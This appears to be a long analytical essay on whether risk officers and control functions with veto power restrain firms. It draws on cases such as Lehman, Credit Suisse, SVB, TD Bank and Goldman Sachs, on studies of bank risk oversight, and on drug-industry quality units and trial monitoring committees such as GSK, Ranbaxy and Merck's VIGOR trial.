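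Lehman's stress tests, which estimate losses in a crisis, had a similar gap. They excluded commercial property and private equity because those assets rarely traded. The exclusion did little harm while Lehman owned few of these assets, but the firm kept it as it bought more, and the regulator knew. Until late 2007 the tests also left out, apparently by accident, buyout loans that Lehman had promised but not yet made. In 2008 staff tried including the property and private equity, but nobody showed the results to senior management. One test put the potential loss at $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from the assets that the regular tests left out.

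Antoncic also objected to the volume of lending. When the head of the committee that reviewed large loans told her he liked all the deals under consideration, she replied that he could like one deal or another, but not all of them at once. Lehman had a limit on single transactions, but it committed about $10 billion more than that limit would have allowed across 24 of its largest high-risk loans.

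Some of Lehman's business heads agreed with Antoncic. Michael Gelband, who ran fixed income, and his colleague Alex Kirk opposed some of the loans, but the executive committee went ahead with many of those anyway. Valukas cites press reports from before the bankruptcy that said Lehman had removed both Antoncic and Gelband in 2007 because they opposed the build-up of risky assets.

But Richard Fuld, the chief executive, told Valukas that Gelband's division had not opposed more lending and just did not want the loans on its own balance sheet. Fuld and his colleagues also had reason to expand while rivals retreated, because the same strategy had worked in earlier downturns. Fuld later admitted that Lehman had underestimated the crisis. The firm reported losses of $2.8 billion and $3.9 billion in its last two quarters.

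Valukas found that management regularly disregarded or overruled the risk controls, but he did not find enough evidence for a legal claim over it. The limits Antoncic could point to were internal tools, and the managers she was trying to restrain could change them or lawfully exceed them. Managers had also told the board more than once that they were taking more risk, but not how far or for how long they had exceeded the limits. The directors generally said they would have liked to know more about serious and lasting breaches, but would not necessarily have acted.

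### Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank leave warnings unanswered

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos Capital Management, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, defaulted in March 2021. The bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss (2021), which held more than 80 interviews and found that the bank's systems had identified the risks but the unit serving Archegos had "systematically ignored" them, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos*. Days before the collapse, Credit Suisse returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos.

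*What does Credit Suisse investigation into Archegos fiasco reveal?* (Moharkan, 2021) quotes the finding that the business and the risk department both failed to control limit breaches because supervisors on each side did not do their jobs. The business had two heads, and each believed the other was running the part that dealt with Archegos. Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster* describes a bank that feared losing a client more than the risks the client brought, and a risk department that was not tough enough.

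The warnings also had a route to the top through a senior committee set up to pass on important information about risk. The bank's chief financial officer sat on that committee and headed the two subsidiaries that held the Archegos trades. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* points out that US rules require a governing body to review quarterly reports on such exposures. If he had seen those reports, he might have raised the persistent breaches with the committee, but it is not known who was responsible for the reports.

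Credit Suisse said it had ousted nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay, a little over 1% of its Archegos loss. Lincoln Daily News' *Credit Suisse's Archegos post mortem slams management* (2021) reported that the law firm Paul, Weiss found no evidence of fraud. It is unclear whether the risk staff had come to side with the business they oversaw or expected to lose if they pressed the point.

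Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed in March 2023. The San Francisco Standard's *Fed faults itself, Silicon Valley Bank executives for collapse* (2023) reports that the vacancy lasted roughly a year, during a period of fast growth, and that executives' pay included no incentives tied to risk management. The previous chief risk officer left around April 2022, just as interest rates were starting to rise, which lowers the value of bonds a bank already owns.

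In the same month, the bank hired a consultant, who concluded that its deposits were safer than the bank had thought, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*. If a bank assumes that depositors will keep their money in the bank longer, its models can show less danger from rising rates even though it owns the same bonds. A CRO would normally be the person to question such a change.

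The bank also failed its own tests of whether it could withstand a run on deposits, and it removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. American Banker's *Fed's Barr* reports that the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage their risks, and its own supervisors for not making sure the bank fixed the problems they found. A bank that left its regulator's warnings unresolved might have ignored a CRO too, so the vacancy may have been more a symptom of the problem than its cause.

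### TD Bank freezes the compliance budget

In October 2024, TD Bank's US business pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the law that requires banks to guard against it. TD agreed to pay $3.1 billion to several US agencies, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). Our Today reported that about $1.89 billion of this was for the criminal case, in which the bank also accepted an outside monitor for three years.

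For almost ten years, senior executives had enforced what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", which meant that no budget, including the one for detecting money laundering, was supposed to grow from year to year. The US Department of Justice found that the bank's automated system monitored only about 8% of transaction volume. The system omitted most cheques and all domestic transfers through the main electronic payment network. Between January 2018 and April 2024, about $18.3 trillion of activity went unmonitored.

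A frozen budget leaves less money to check each transaction as the bank grows. If transactions increase by 8% a year, they double in nine years, which halves the money available to check each one, even before inflation. Compliance officers cannot object to transactions the system never shows them, and the executives who set the budget never have to reject a particular warning.

ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* recounts that federal regulators and TD's internal auditors both raised concerns about the bank's monitoring programme. The programme nonetheless stayed "effectively static", and the bank postponed and cancelled projects to improve it. Internal auditors can report gaps but don't control the money needed to fix them.

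In its plea agreement, TD accepted the US Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* as true and accurate. A company that wants to settle has reason to accept the prosecutors' wording, especially about motives. But the share of transactions monitored is easy to check, and the bank would have had little to gain by conceding a wrong figure.

### Goldman Sachs cuts its mortgage holdings

By mid-December 2006 Goldman Sachs had lost money on mortgages for ten trading days in a row. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee report, states that the firm's mortgage department calculated it still had a $6 billion net long position in subprime assets, so it would lose money if their prices fell. David Viniar, the chief financial officer, read the firm's profit and loss figures every day, and on 14 December he called a meeting of the traders, their bosses and staff from the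 independent control and risk groups.

In a statement to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Viniar said that he and his colleagues debated the positions in detail and reached no firm conclusion about where the market was heading. They decided to reduce their exposure anyway and get "closer to home". Nobody had to prove that subprime mortgages would collapse, because recent losses and unusual volatility were reason enough to hold less.

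Goldman went beyond reducing its mortgage exposure, and by February 2007 it had a net short position of about $10 billion, which would profit if mortgages fell in value. The firm's risk limits later constrained this bet too. In August 2007, when a standard measure of the whole firm's possible losses reached a record $165 million, Goldman's president, Gary Cohn, wrote to the mortgage managers: "There is no room for debate – we must get down now." They sold part of the short position. Lehman's executives, by contrast, raised their risk limit that year when they exceeded it.

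Goldman's caution protected Goldman, but a control function that works well for a firm can still leave the risk with others. In autumn 2006 Goldman had already designed a security to transfer the risk of $1.2 billion of its mortgage assets to outside investors. After Viniar's meeting, an internal summary, listed in the hearing record of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, urged staff to "be aggressive distributing things". The subcommittee concluded that Goldman had put its own financial interests before those of its clients.

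### Did standing matter more than the reporting line?

Reformers often want risk officers to report to more senior executives. In 2005 HBOS replaced a head of regulatory risk who reported to the finance chief with a risk director who reported to the chief executive, but its controls got worse. At Goldman the finance chief himself pressed for a decision, and Craig Broderick, the chief risk officer, did not attend the December meeting, according to the record of his interview with the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC, 2010).

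The Goldman Sachs and HBOS cases support the argument that a risk officer's standing matters more than whom the officer reports to. At Goldman, Viniar could call senior traders to a meeting and expect them to act on its decisions. HBOS's risk directors were new to risk management and on their way to other jobs, and the FCA and PRA doubt they knew enough to challenge senior colleagues' explanations. Lehman is less helpful for judging which matters more, because its risk function both reported to a business head and lacked authority in practice.

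But Gelband could not stop the loans even though he ran one of Lehman's largest divisions. His chief executive wanted growth. Viniar faced no such opponent. The day before Viniar's meeting, Dan Sparks, the head of Goldman's mortgage business, had told the firm's risk committee about growing stress in the subprime market. Sparks was already worried about the positions Viniar wanted to cut, so the episode is weaker evidence of what happens when finance and risk staff confront a determined business.

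Goldman also had better evidence, because its mortgage positions produced a gain or loss every day. Broderick told the commission that a firm making or losing money without knowing why might be running a risk it had not considered. Much of what Lehman bought rarely traded, so it had no run of daily losses to alarm anyone. Lehman also left those assets out of its stress tests because they rarely traded.

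Timing also helped Goldman, which could still find buyers in December 2006. From mid-2007 Lehman struggled to sell assets without heavy losses, which would also have made outsiders doubt the value of the assets it kept. Acting on an objection would have cost a firm a modest amount of profit in 2006 but could have threatened its survival a year later.

We cannot tell from one success whether standing, a sympathetic business head, good data or early timing made the difference, and we call it a success partly in hindsight. If subprime prices had recovered in 2007, Viniar's meeting might now be cited as an example of expensive timidity. Comparisons across many banks are a better guide to which of these factors matter.

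## Do banks with stronger risk officers take less risk?

Studies comparing many banks have results that seem to conflict. Before the 2008 crisis, US banks that gave their risk chief high rank and pay tended to take less risk. But when US law forced large banks to set up risk committees and appoint risk chiefs, their risk did not measurably fall. The studies measured different things, and only one covered risk managers who could refuse a particular transaction.

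### Rank and pay

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. They went through annual reports and other filings for 1999 to 2007 and recorded five things about each company:

- whether the CRO was an executive officer;
- whether the CRO was one of the five best-paid executives;
- the CRO's pay as a share of the chief executive's;
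- whether any outside director on the board committee that oversaw risk had worked in banking;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

They combined the five into an index, using a statistical method that gives more weight to measures that tend to move together. They then compared the index with several kinds of risk, including tail risk, the danger of very large losses. They measured tail risk as the average fall in a company's shares on the worst 5% of days for the US stock market.

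When a company's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk was 0.62 standard deviations lower the next year. The comparison is within each company over time, so permanent differences between companies can't explain the result. Companies with a high index in 2006 also held fewer mortgage securities without government backing, and a smaller share of their loans went bad in 2007 and 2008. The caution did not seem to hurt shareholders, because companies with a high index earned more for each unit of risk.

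The main difficulty is that a cautious bank may take fewer risks and also pay its chief risk officer well, without the pay reducing the risk. Ellul and Yerramilli call this underlying caution risk culture. They tried to account for it by predicting each company's index from its risk and other characteristics at least three years earlier, and they still found the link. But a new chief executive who makes a bank more cautious and promotes the chief risk officer at the same time could still produce the same pattern.

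The pay figures are also rough. Companies disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives, and the CRO was among them in about 20% of cases. For the other CROs, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed a figure just below the fifth-highest pay. If a company reported no CRO, they used the finance chief's pay where they had it. They argue that these guesses make a link harder to find.

Pay also appears in research on mortgages that lenders made in order to sell. A lender that plans to sell a loan has less reason to check the borrower, because somebody else will bear the loss. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, found that stronger risk management departments partly offset this problem. According to Ellul and Yerramilli, they measured strength by the risk manager's share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives, and lenders where that share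 was higher had fewer defaults. (A footnote in the same paper describes the measure as the finance chief's power, so it is not entirely clear whose pay it was.)

Some loans were easier to sell than others for reasons that had little to do with the borrower, which gave Keys and colleagues a good natural experiment that helped isolate the effect of selling loans. It does not show what would happen if a careless lender gave its risk manager a rise, because lenders that are already careful may pay their risk managers more.

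In the theory of Landier and colleagues, a risk manager works best when he gains little from risky successes. High pay can be consistent with this theory, because a large salary need not depend on the trades he approves. Neither pay study separates the amount of pay from what it rewards.

### The power to refuse a loan

Much clearer evidence comes from a large European bank that required a risk manager's approval for some mortgages but not others. In *Playing the devil's advocate*, Berg (2014) analysed 76,372 applications from February 2008 to September 2011 and found that the risk managers' involvement cut defaults by more than half. The published version (Berg, 2015) has the same main result.

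A loan officer entered the applicant's details, and the bank's computer calculated a rating and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. The loan officer could approve the safer applications alone. About 11% of all applications went to a risk manager, who read the documents, never spoke to the applicant and made the final decision, usually within a day or two. In one case, the applicants wanted an old house that clearly needed refurbishment. Nobody had included the cost of the work, and the applicants could not afford it on their income, so the risk manager refused the loan.

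The two kinds of staff had opposite incentives. The bank paid loan officers according to how much they lent, while risk managers received a fixed salary and took the blame if too many borrowers defaulted. To stop the risk managers from refusing everything, there was an understanding that they would accept a certain share of applications.

Berg used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off. Comparing all reviewed loans with the rest would have been misleading, because the reviewed applicants were riskier to begin with. From May 2009, applicants borrowing between 90% and 100% of a home's value needed a risk manager's approval if their rating was 6 or worse, but not if it was 5. Applicants with these two ratings are similar, but those rated 6 should default slightly more often. If they default much less often, the review is the likely reason.

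Within two years, 4.36% of the loans rated 5 defaulted, compared with 2.54% of those rated 6. After adjusting for how defaults vary with the rating on each side of the cut-off, Berg estimates that the review lowered the odds of default by 66%. There was no such drop before May 2009, when neither group needed approval.

Berg used the rule change for a second test, comparing loans that began to need approval in May 2009 with loans whose treatment stayed the same. The odds of default fell almost 60% further in the first group, and the fall came suddenly that month. A gradual improvement in the economy would not produce that pattern.

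The risk managers achieved this while accepting about 80% of the applications they saw. Suppose 100 people apply, five of whom would default. If the risk managers refuse 20 people, including three of those five, two of the 80 remaining borrowers default, and the default rate falls from 5% to 2.5%. A veto holder can therefore make a large difference by refusing few proposals, as long as they are the right ones.

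Refusals may not be the only reason fewer of the applications that needed approval became loans. Only 28% of them did, compared with 43% of the others, and refusing one in five would not produce a gap that wide. Some applicants may have gone elsewhere while they waited, or loan officers may have dropped applications they expected to be refused, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

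The refusals probably saved the bank money, but Berg's estimate of how much is shaky. He puts the default rate of the refused loans at 15% over two years, but a formula in his footnote implies 10%. Even at 10%, about 5% of these loans would default each year. If the bank recovered about 69% of a loan after a default, the average expected for loans that needed approval, it would lose about 1.5% a year on the refused loans, more than the margin of about 1% it would earn on them.

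Berg attributes the result to the opposed incentives. He tested whether risk managers did better because they had more experience, but their review helped experienced and inexperienced loan officers equally. He also tested whether loan officers were too lenient with existing customers, but the review mattered no more for those customers than for new ones. All the risk managers had similar incentives, however, so Berg could not test how a second reviewer who was also paid by volume would have done. Some of the benefit may come from having any second person read the file.

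### Trying again until the computer agrees

A bank could avoid arguments between loan officers and risk managers by letting a computer reject bad loans. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines 242,011 consumer loan applications at a major European bank that did this. The computer rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 and rejected anyone rated worse than a cut-off. Loan officers could not override the decision, but they could change the applicant's details and request a new rating.

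The loan officers earned a bonus for each loan they made, worth up to 25% of their fixed salary, and lost nothing if the borrower defaulted. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 and left the officers' sales targets unchanged.

In one case an officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with €23,000 of debts and an income of €1,900 a month. The application was rated 12, one notch too low to pass. The officer raised the recorded income to €1,950 and cut the recorded debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, which made it fail, put them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

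Some corrections are honest, but the pattern suggests that many were not. Officers requested more new ratings for applications that had just failed, and when the bank moved the cut-off, the extra attempts shifted to applications that just failed the new one. Experienced officers and those who had made few loans in recent months tried more often. After allowing for other differences between loans, Berg and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of attempts went with a 10–15% higher default rate. Defaults were also more common when the attempts came within minutes rather than days.

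The bank's managers would have had trouble noticing this. The official records kept only final attempts, and 13% of those fell below the cut-off, compared with 20% of all attempts. One risk management system stored every attempt, but the risk staff rarely used it. They checked the paperwork for a random sample of loans, but only after the bank had lent the money.

Lehman's executives raised a limit, but in this kind of failure the rule stays the same and staff change the facts they enter. The computer had complete formal authority, but all its information came from the people it was supposed to restrain.

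Loan officers at the mortgage bank could also change an application's entries to keep it away from a risk manager. Berg had both the first and final entries, so he could work out which loans should have gone for review. On that basis, the estimated effect of a review shrank from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, so gaming weakened the check there without defeating it. He also cites Brown and colleagues (2013), who found that loan officers responded to risk controls by exaggerating their personal impressions of borrowers. A human reviewer can be misled too, but can at least question a suspicious change, such as a sudden halving of a customer's reported debts.

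### When the law requires a risk chief

The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010, and the rules made under it required listed banks with at least $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee on their board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of these requirements by following 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared banks that had to change with banks above the same thresholds that already complied.

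The main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. It fell in both groups after the law passed, but no further at the banks that had to add a committee than at the others. At the banks that had to appoint a CRO, risk ended up higher relative to the comparison group, by 23% of the median bank's risk.

The crisis probably explains that increase. The comparison banks' share prices had swung more during it, so those swings had further to shrink afterwards. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, appointing a CRO no longer had a statistically significant effect on share price movements.

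Only 14 of the 94 banks had to add a committee, and only four had to appoint a CRO. The researchers found no jump in risk at the $10 billion threshold for committees. They could not run the same test for CROs because only three usable banks were close enough to the $50 billion threshold.

*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), by the same team, summarises a later version with data up to 2018. The team ran 120 statistical tests with different measures and comparison groups. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of the tests, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the rest. If they used the usual 5% standard for significance, chance would produce about 2.5% in each direction, so the tests provide almost no evidence that the requirement reduced risk. But the tests overlap heavily, and running many of them does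 not make up for the small number of banks.

The researchers counted anyone with "risk" in an executive title as a CRO. They could not tell from public filings whether that person had the right experience or reported directly to the chief executive. They suggest that some banks may have created the post without giving it any power. Better information may also have led some banks to take less risk and others to take more, leaving the average unchanged.

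Newer research on risk committees supports this result. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* no fall in risk at banks that the law forced to set up a committee. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower risk, especially if its members knew more about risk. That finding depends on how risk is measured, because those banks had smaller extreme losses but more volatile share prices overall.

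Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of these committees and concluded that the committees actively monitor managers and don't just approve their proposals. The chairs have an obvious reason to describe their work that way. They complained that the tasks regulators require left them less time for monitoring.

Who a bank's chief risk officer (CRO) reports to may matter more than whether the bank has one. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), who found that in 2007 and 2008 shareholders did better at banks whose CRO reported to the board, while having a risk committee made no difference. Share returns in a crash are only an indirect measure of how much risk a bank chose to take.

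### A risk chief who wants more risk

Appointing a chief risk officer (CRO) may even have led some banks to take more risk. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied banks' use of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a currency or a loan. They examined the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010, according to a University of Toronto account of the work. Banks with a CRO held more of the newer, riskier kinds, such as credit derivatives, but no more of the traditional ones, such as futures.

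They offer two explanations. The first is that the CROs had their own agenda. Risk experts gained influence at banks in the turbulent 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when few people worried about disasters. To show that they were still useful, they began to claim they could raise profits for a given amount of risk. On this view, a bank that stayed well below its risk limits was wasting its shareholders' money. According to an American Sociological Association release on the study, CROs saw derivatives as tools for taking risk up to the allowed limit.

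The risk chief comes to share the traders' aim because the profession has redefined good risk management. This is a form of capture that requires no bribe or job offer.

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin call the second explanation "organizational licensing". Trading desk managers see that the bank has appointed someone to look after risk, so they police their own trades less. The name comes from moral licensing, the psychologists' term for people feeling freer to do something bad after they have done something good.

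An extra check can make things worse if the person already checking relaxes. In a hypothetical bank, a desk manager catches 80% of bad trades and nobody else checks, so 20% get through. If the bank adds a CRO who catches half of the ones the manager misses, only 10% get through. But if the manager relaxes and now catches only 50%, then 25% get through, more than before the bank added the CRO.

The link between CROs and derivatives is better established than either explanation. Banks that plan to trade more complex derivatives have more reason to hire a risk expert, so those plans could have led to the CRO's appointment rather than the reverse. Large holdings also do not necessarily mean large losses, since banks use some derivatives to protect themselves. In Canada, many banks appointed CROs before the crisis and had much less trouble with derivatives. In the Toronto account, Pernell calls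 this a puzzle and asks whether Canadian CROs had a different agenda or stricter superiors.

### A title or a decision?

The table separates the kind of authority that each team could observe from the result.

| Study | What differed | Did risk staff have to approve the action? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | The CRO's rank and pay, and the quality of the risk committee | Not measured | Less risk where these were stronger |
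| Keys and colleagues | The strength of the risk department | Not measured | Better loans where it was stronger |
| Berg | Whether a loan needed a risk manager's approval | Yes | Defaults more than halved |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Whether the law forced a bank to add a committee or a CRO | Not measured | No clear effect |
| Stulz and colleagues | Whether a bank chose to have a risk committee | Not measured | Smaller extreme losses only at banks that chose one |
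| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | Whether a bank had a CRO | Not measured | More of the riskier derivatives |

The distinction between having a risk office and having power over a specific decision may reconcile these results. A bank can satisfy a law by giving somebody a title without changing anything on the trading floor. At the bank Berg studied, a loan could not go ahead until a risk manager agreed. High rank and pay would fall between the two, as signs that colleagues probably have to take the CRO seriously.

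But power alone is not enough. According to the Toronto account, many of the CROs in the derivatives study had just become senior executives and gained much more power. If they used it to encourage risky trading, a stronger CRO made the bank less safe. The risk managers in Berg's study had power and took the blame for defaults, so they had a reason to use that power to prevent defaults.

The results could also be explained by whether a bank wants the check. The bank Berg studied chose its own approval rules, and the banks with highly paid CROs chose to pay them well. The banks that Dodd-Frank forced to add a separate committee had previously chosen not to have one. Some may have been simple lenders that didn't need one, while others may have resisted the oversight. A bank that wants a check is also more likely to give it real authority, so the two explanations are hard to separate with data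 on whole banks.

The measures of success also differ. Risk managers can halve defaults on the loans they review and barely change the figures for the whole bank. On Berg's numbers, those loans made up about 8% of the mortgages the bank granted. Without the review, the default rate on all its mortgages would have been roughly 3.1% instead of 2.8%. Such a difference would hardly show in the share price, so studies of share prices could miss a veto that works.

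Berg's evidence also comes from decisions in which a veto cost the bank little, since the average application that went to a risk manager was for about €139,000. The risk managers knew they were expected to approve most of what they saw. None of these researchers observed a CRO trying to stop a deal that the chief executive badly wanted, the situation Antoncic faced at Lehman.

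## Why have some vetoes in drug companies held and others failed?

In December 2006 a committee of outside scientists advised Pfizer to stop the main trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug that had cost the company close to $1 billion. The committee could only advise, but Pfizer dropped the drug within a day. At a GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) factory in Puerto Rico, the quality unit had legal authority to reject any batch, yet the factory shipped defective drugs it made between 2001 and 2005. Pfizer followed the advice largely because nobody at the company had seen the results and because it had little to gain by arguing.

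### Who may release a batch

The Code of Federal Regulations gives a US drug factory's quality unit the right to reject products and the means to judge them. The unit can review production records to check for errors and confirm that any were fully investigated. It must also have adequate laboratories, so it need not rely on the production staff's tests. But the section that creates the unit does not specify whom it reports to or when the company may dismiss its members.

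The unit's responsibilities must be in writing. The trade publication FDAnews reproduced an inspection finding about a factory whose written procedures left out the unit's authority to approve and reject batches. Someone outside the unit had reviewed the manufacturing and quality records for a batch of lidocaine cream, an anaesthetic, and released the batch.

The European Union puts a named individual in charge of releasing each batch of a drug. Each licensed manufacturer must appoint at least one Qualified Person, whose education and experience must meet standards in EU law, as *Will the EU Concept of the QP spread the World?* explains. Under guidance in the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), a Qualified Person certifies every batch before release. According to GMP-Verlag's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*, the certificate means that the batch complies with national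 law, the drug's marketing authorisation and good manufacturing practice (the standards for making drugs).

One person cannot check everything in a large factory. *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force* describes some duties that the Qualified Person must carry out personally and 21 others that colleagues can perform. The Qualified Person may rely on those colleagues, but needs "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". A signature shows who is answerable for a bad batch but does not give that person better information. A manufacturer with several Qualified Persons could also, in principle, take a doubtful batch to the one most likely to approve it.

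### Who may see the results of a trial

A data monitoring committee protects the patients in a drug trial. In a blinded trial, patients and their doctors do not know who is taking the new drug, because that knowledge could change how they report or treat symptoms. A statistician unblinds the results for the committee by matching each one to the treatment the patient received, so the committee can see whether more people are dying in one group.

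It is hard to tell when a gap between the groups is more than bad luck. Statisticians use the P value, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the drug made no difference. A common standard treats anything below 5% as significant, but a committee that looks at the results repeatedly has more chances to mistake luck for a real difference. *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* (DeMets, Pocock and Julian, 1999) puts the risk of a false alarm at nearly 19% for five looks. That seems too high, since the standard calculation for equally spaced looks gives about 14% for five and 19% for ten, but even 14% is far above 5%.

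Trials therefore often set a stopping boundary in advance, a stricter level of evidence that the committee will treat as grounds to stop. For example, the *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* trial scheduled interim analyses after 172 and 344 deaths in a study of ways to ventilate patients with severe lung failure. The committee would treat harm as proven beyond reasonable doubt if more patients were dying under the more aggressive treatment and the P value was below 1%.

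A boundary sets the burden of proof before anyone knows which answer will be expensive. But it doesn't make the decision automatic. DeMets, Pocock and Julian describe such boundaries as guidelines, because a committee may also have to weigh side effects or the results of other trials.

### GSK ships tablets with a known defect

In 2010 the GSK subsidiary that ran the company's factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico, agreed to plead guilty to releasing adulterated drugs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty & Pay $750 Million*. Under US law, a drug is adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, so prosecutors did not have to show that any tablet had hurt someone.

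They alleged that the factory had failed to keep microbes out of an injectable anti-nausea drug and a skin ointment. Its slow-release tablets of the antidepressant Paxil split in two, so a patient might take a piece with no active drug or one that released the drug all at once. Some diabetes tablets may have contained too much or too little of the active ingredient. The factory also put tablets of different drugs or strengths in the same bottle.

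GSK had called the splitting of the tablets a "critical defect", so people in the company knew it was serious. Either the quality unit approved those tablets or the factory released them without the unit's approval. The Justice Department did not say which in its announcement.

According to CPHI Online, Cheryl Eckard, a GSK quality assurance manager, said in a lawsuit that she had warned the company. GSK dismissed her. JURIST's *GlaxoSmithKline settles false-claim lawsuit for $750 million* (2010) traces the case to the suit she filed in 2004 under a law that lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and share the proceeds. GSK and its subsidiary paid $150 million in the criminal case and $600 million in the civil one. Eckard received about $96 million, or 22% of the federal government's share of the civil settlement.

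Eckard's warnings were not a veto, because the regulation gives authority to the quality unit as a whole. The unit can approve a batch even if one quality manager objects. A European Qualified Person, by contrast, can at least withhold a certificate that the company needs.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, eventually acted where the unit had not. According to *Pharmaceuticals*, by Eckard's law firm, Getnick & Getnick, the FDA seized all stocks of two of the drugs and put the factory under third-party oversight, and the factory later closed. The guilty plea is good evidence of the defects. It is less certain what managers knew of Eckard's objections and why they dismissed her, because the account of her warnings comes mainly from her side.

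### Ranbaxy falsifies its data

A quality unit that relies on false records will approve bad drugs without knowing it. In 2009, the FDA accused Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, of falsifying data and test results in its applications, according to Business Standard. The year before, the agency had barred about 30 of the company's drugs from the United States because of faults at its Indian factories.

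In 2013 Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven criminal counts, including selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud, failing to report that drugs did not meet their specifications, and deliberately lying to the government (Eban, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'*, 2013). The company agreed to pay $500 million, which the US health department's inspector general described as the largest drug safety settlement with a generic manufacturer up to that time (HHS OIG, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013).

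Dinesh Thakur, who uncovered the problems, was Ranbaxy's head of research information and portfolio management and did not run a quality unit. He said in a statement that the company had been told of the problems and that its failure to correct them "left me with no choice but to alert healthcare authorities" (Associated Press, *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*, 2013). His share of the settlement was about $49 million.

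The loan officers exploited the same weakness when they raised an applicant's recorded income until the computer approved the loan. Unlike the computer, which could not check the income, a quality unit can test the drug itself. That defence fails if the unit's own laboratory falsifies the results.

Rewards like Thakur's and Eckard's give employees a reason to go to the authorities when a firm ignores them, but the process is slow. Six years passed between Eckard's lawsuit and the settlement, and the case covered some drugs that the factory made in 2005, after she had sued.

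### Merck's committee lets the VIGOR trial continue

In the VIGOR trial, Merck tested in more than 8,000 patients whether its new painkiller, Vioxx, was gentler on the stomach than an older one, naproxen. The trial began in January 1999, and the FDA approved Vioxx that May. After the approval, the trial's monitoring committee could still recommend stopping the trial, but it had no authority over sales of the drug.

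NPR's *Timeline* (2007) reports that by 1 November 1999, 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. In its minutes, the committee called the trends "disconcerting" but added that the numbers were small. If those counts are right, the gap was still wide enough that it would have easily crossed a 1% boundary, since chance alone would produce one that wide in about one in 2,000 trials. In December the committee learned that the risk was twice as high on Vioxx, and again voted to continue.

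The committee later said it could not tell whether Vioxx was harming the heart or naproxen was protecting it, as low-dose aspirin does. The uncertainty was real, because the trial had no placebo group. But a patient choosing between the two painkillers faced the same difference in risk whichever explanation was right.

VIGOR also had no plan for analysing heart problems, so the committee asked Merck to write one. Merck wanted to wait and combine the results with those of other trials. Michael Weinblatt, the rheumatologist who chaired the committee, pressed for an immediate analysis. In February 2000 he and Merck agreed to count heart problems reported by the 10th of that month, at least a month before the last patient left the trial.

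Three of the 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group fell outside that limit, and the trial's article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* left them out. The journal's editors later objected that the trial had stopped counting heart problems, which Vioxx might cause, a month before it stopped counting the stomach problems the drug was supposed to prevent. Its authors replied that they had followed a cut-off set in advance and that no correction was necessary. Schnitzer, who had run trials of all the major drugs of this type, told Pharm Exec that the committee had chosen the date. Merck did report the three heart attacks to the FDA in October 2000, a month before the article appeared in print.

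On 7 February 2000 Weinblatt disclosed that he and his wife owned $72,975 of Merck stock. A week later he agreed to a consulting contract with the company worth $60,000 over two years. DeMets, Pocock and Julian had advised that committee members should have no financial investments in the company whose trial they monitor. Weinblatt has said that he exercised independent medical judgment throughout, and his push for an analysis Merck wanted to postpone supports him. Still, nobody can know whether a chair with no financial ties to Merck would have pushed harder.

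Merck has always denied wrongdoing. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, a letter to a medical journal, its spokesman Heinley (2006) called any suggestion that the company had acted improperly "simply false". An investigation described in FDAnews' *Vioxx report clears Merck of ignoring risks* criticised the company's judgment, but less harshly than Merck's critics had. It found a marketing department list of "36 Physicians to Neutralize" but no evidence that senior managers had encouraged such practices.

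Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial showed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. By then, about 20 million Americans had taken it. The company later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle thousands of lawsuits, without admitting fault. Doctors and the FDA would have found it hard to overlook VIGOR ending a few months early, though that alone would not have taken Vioxx off the market.

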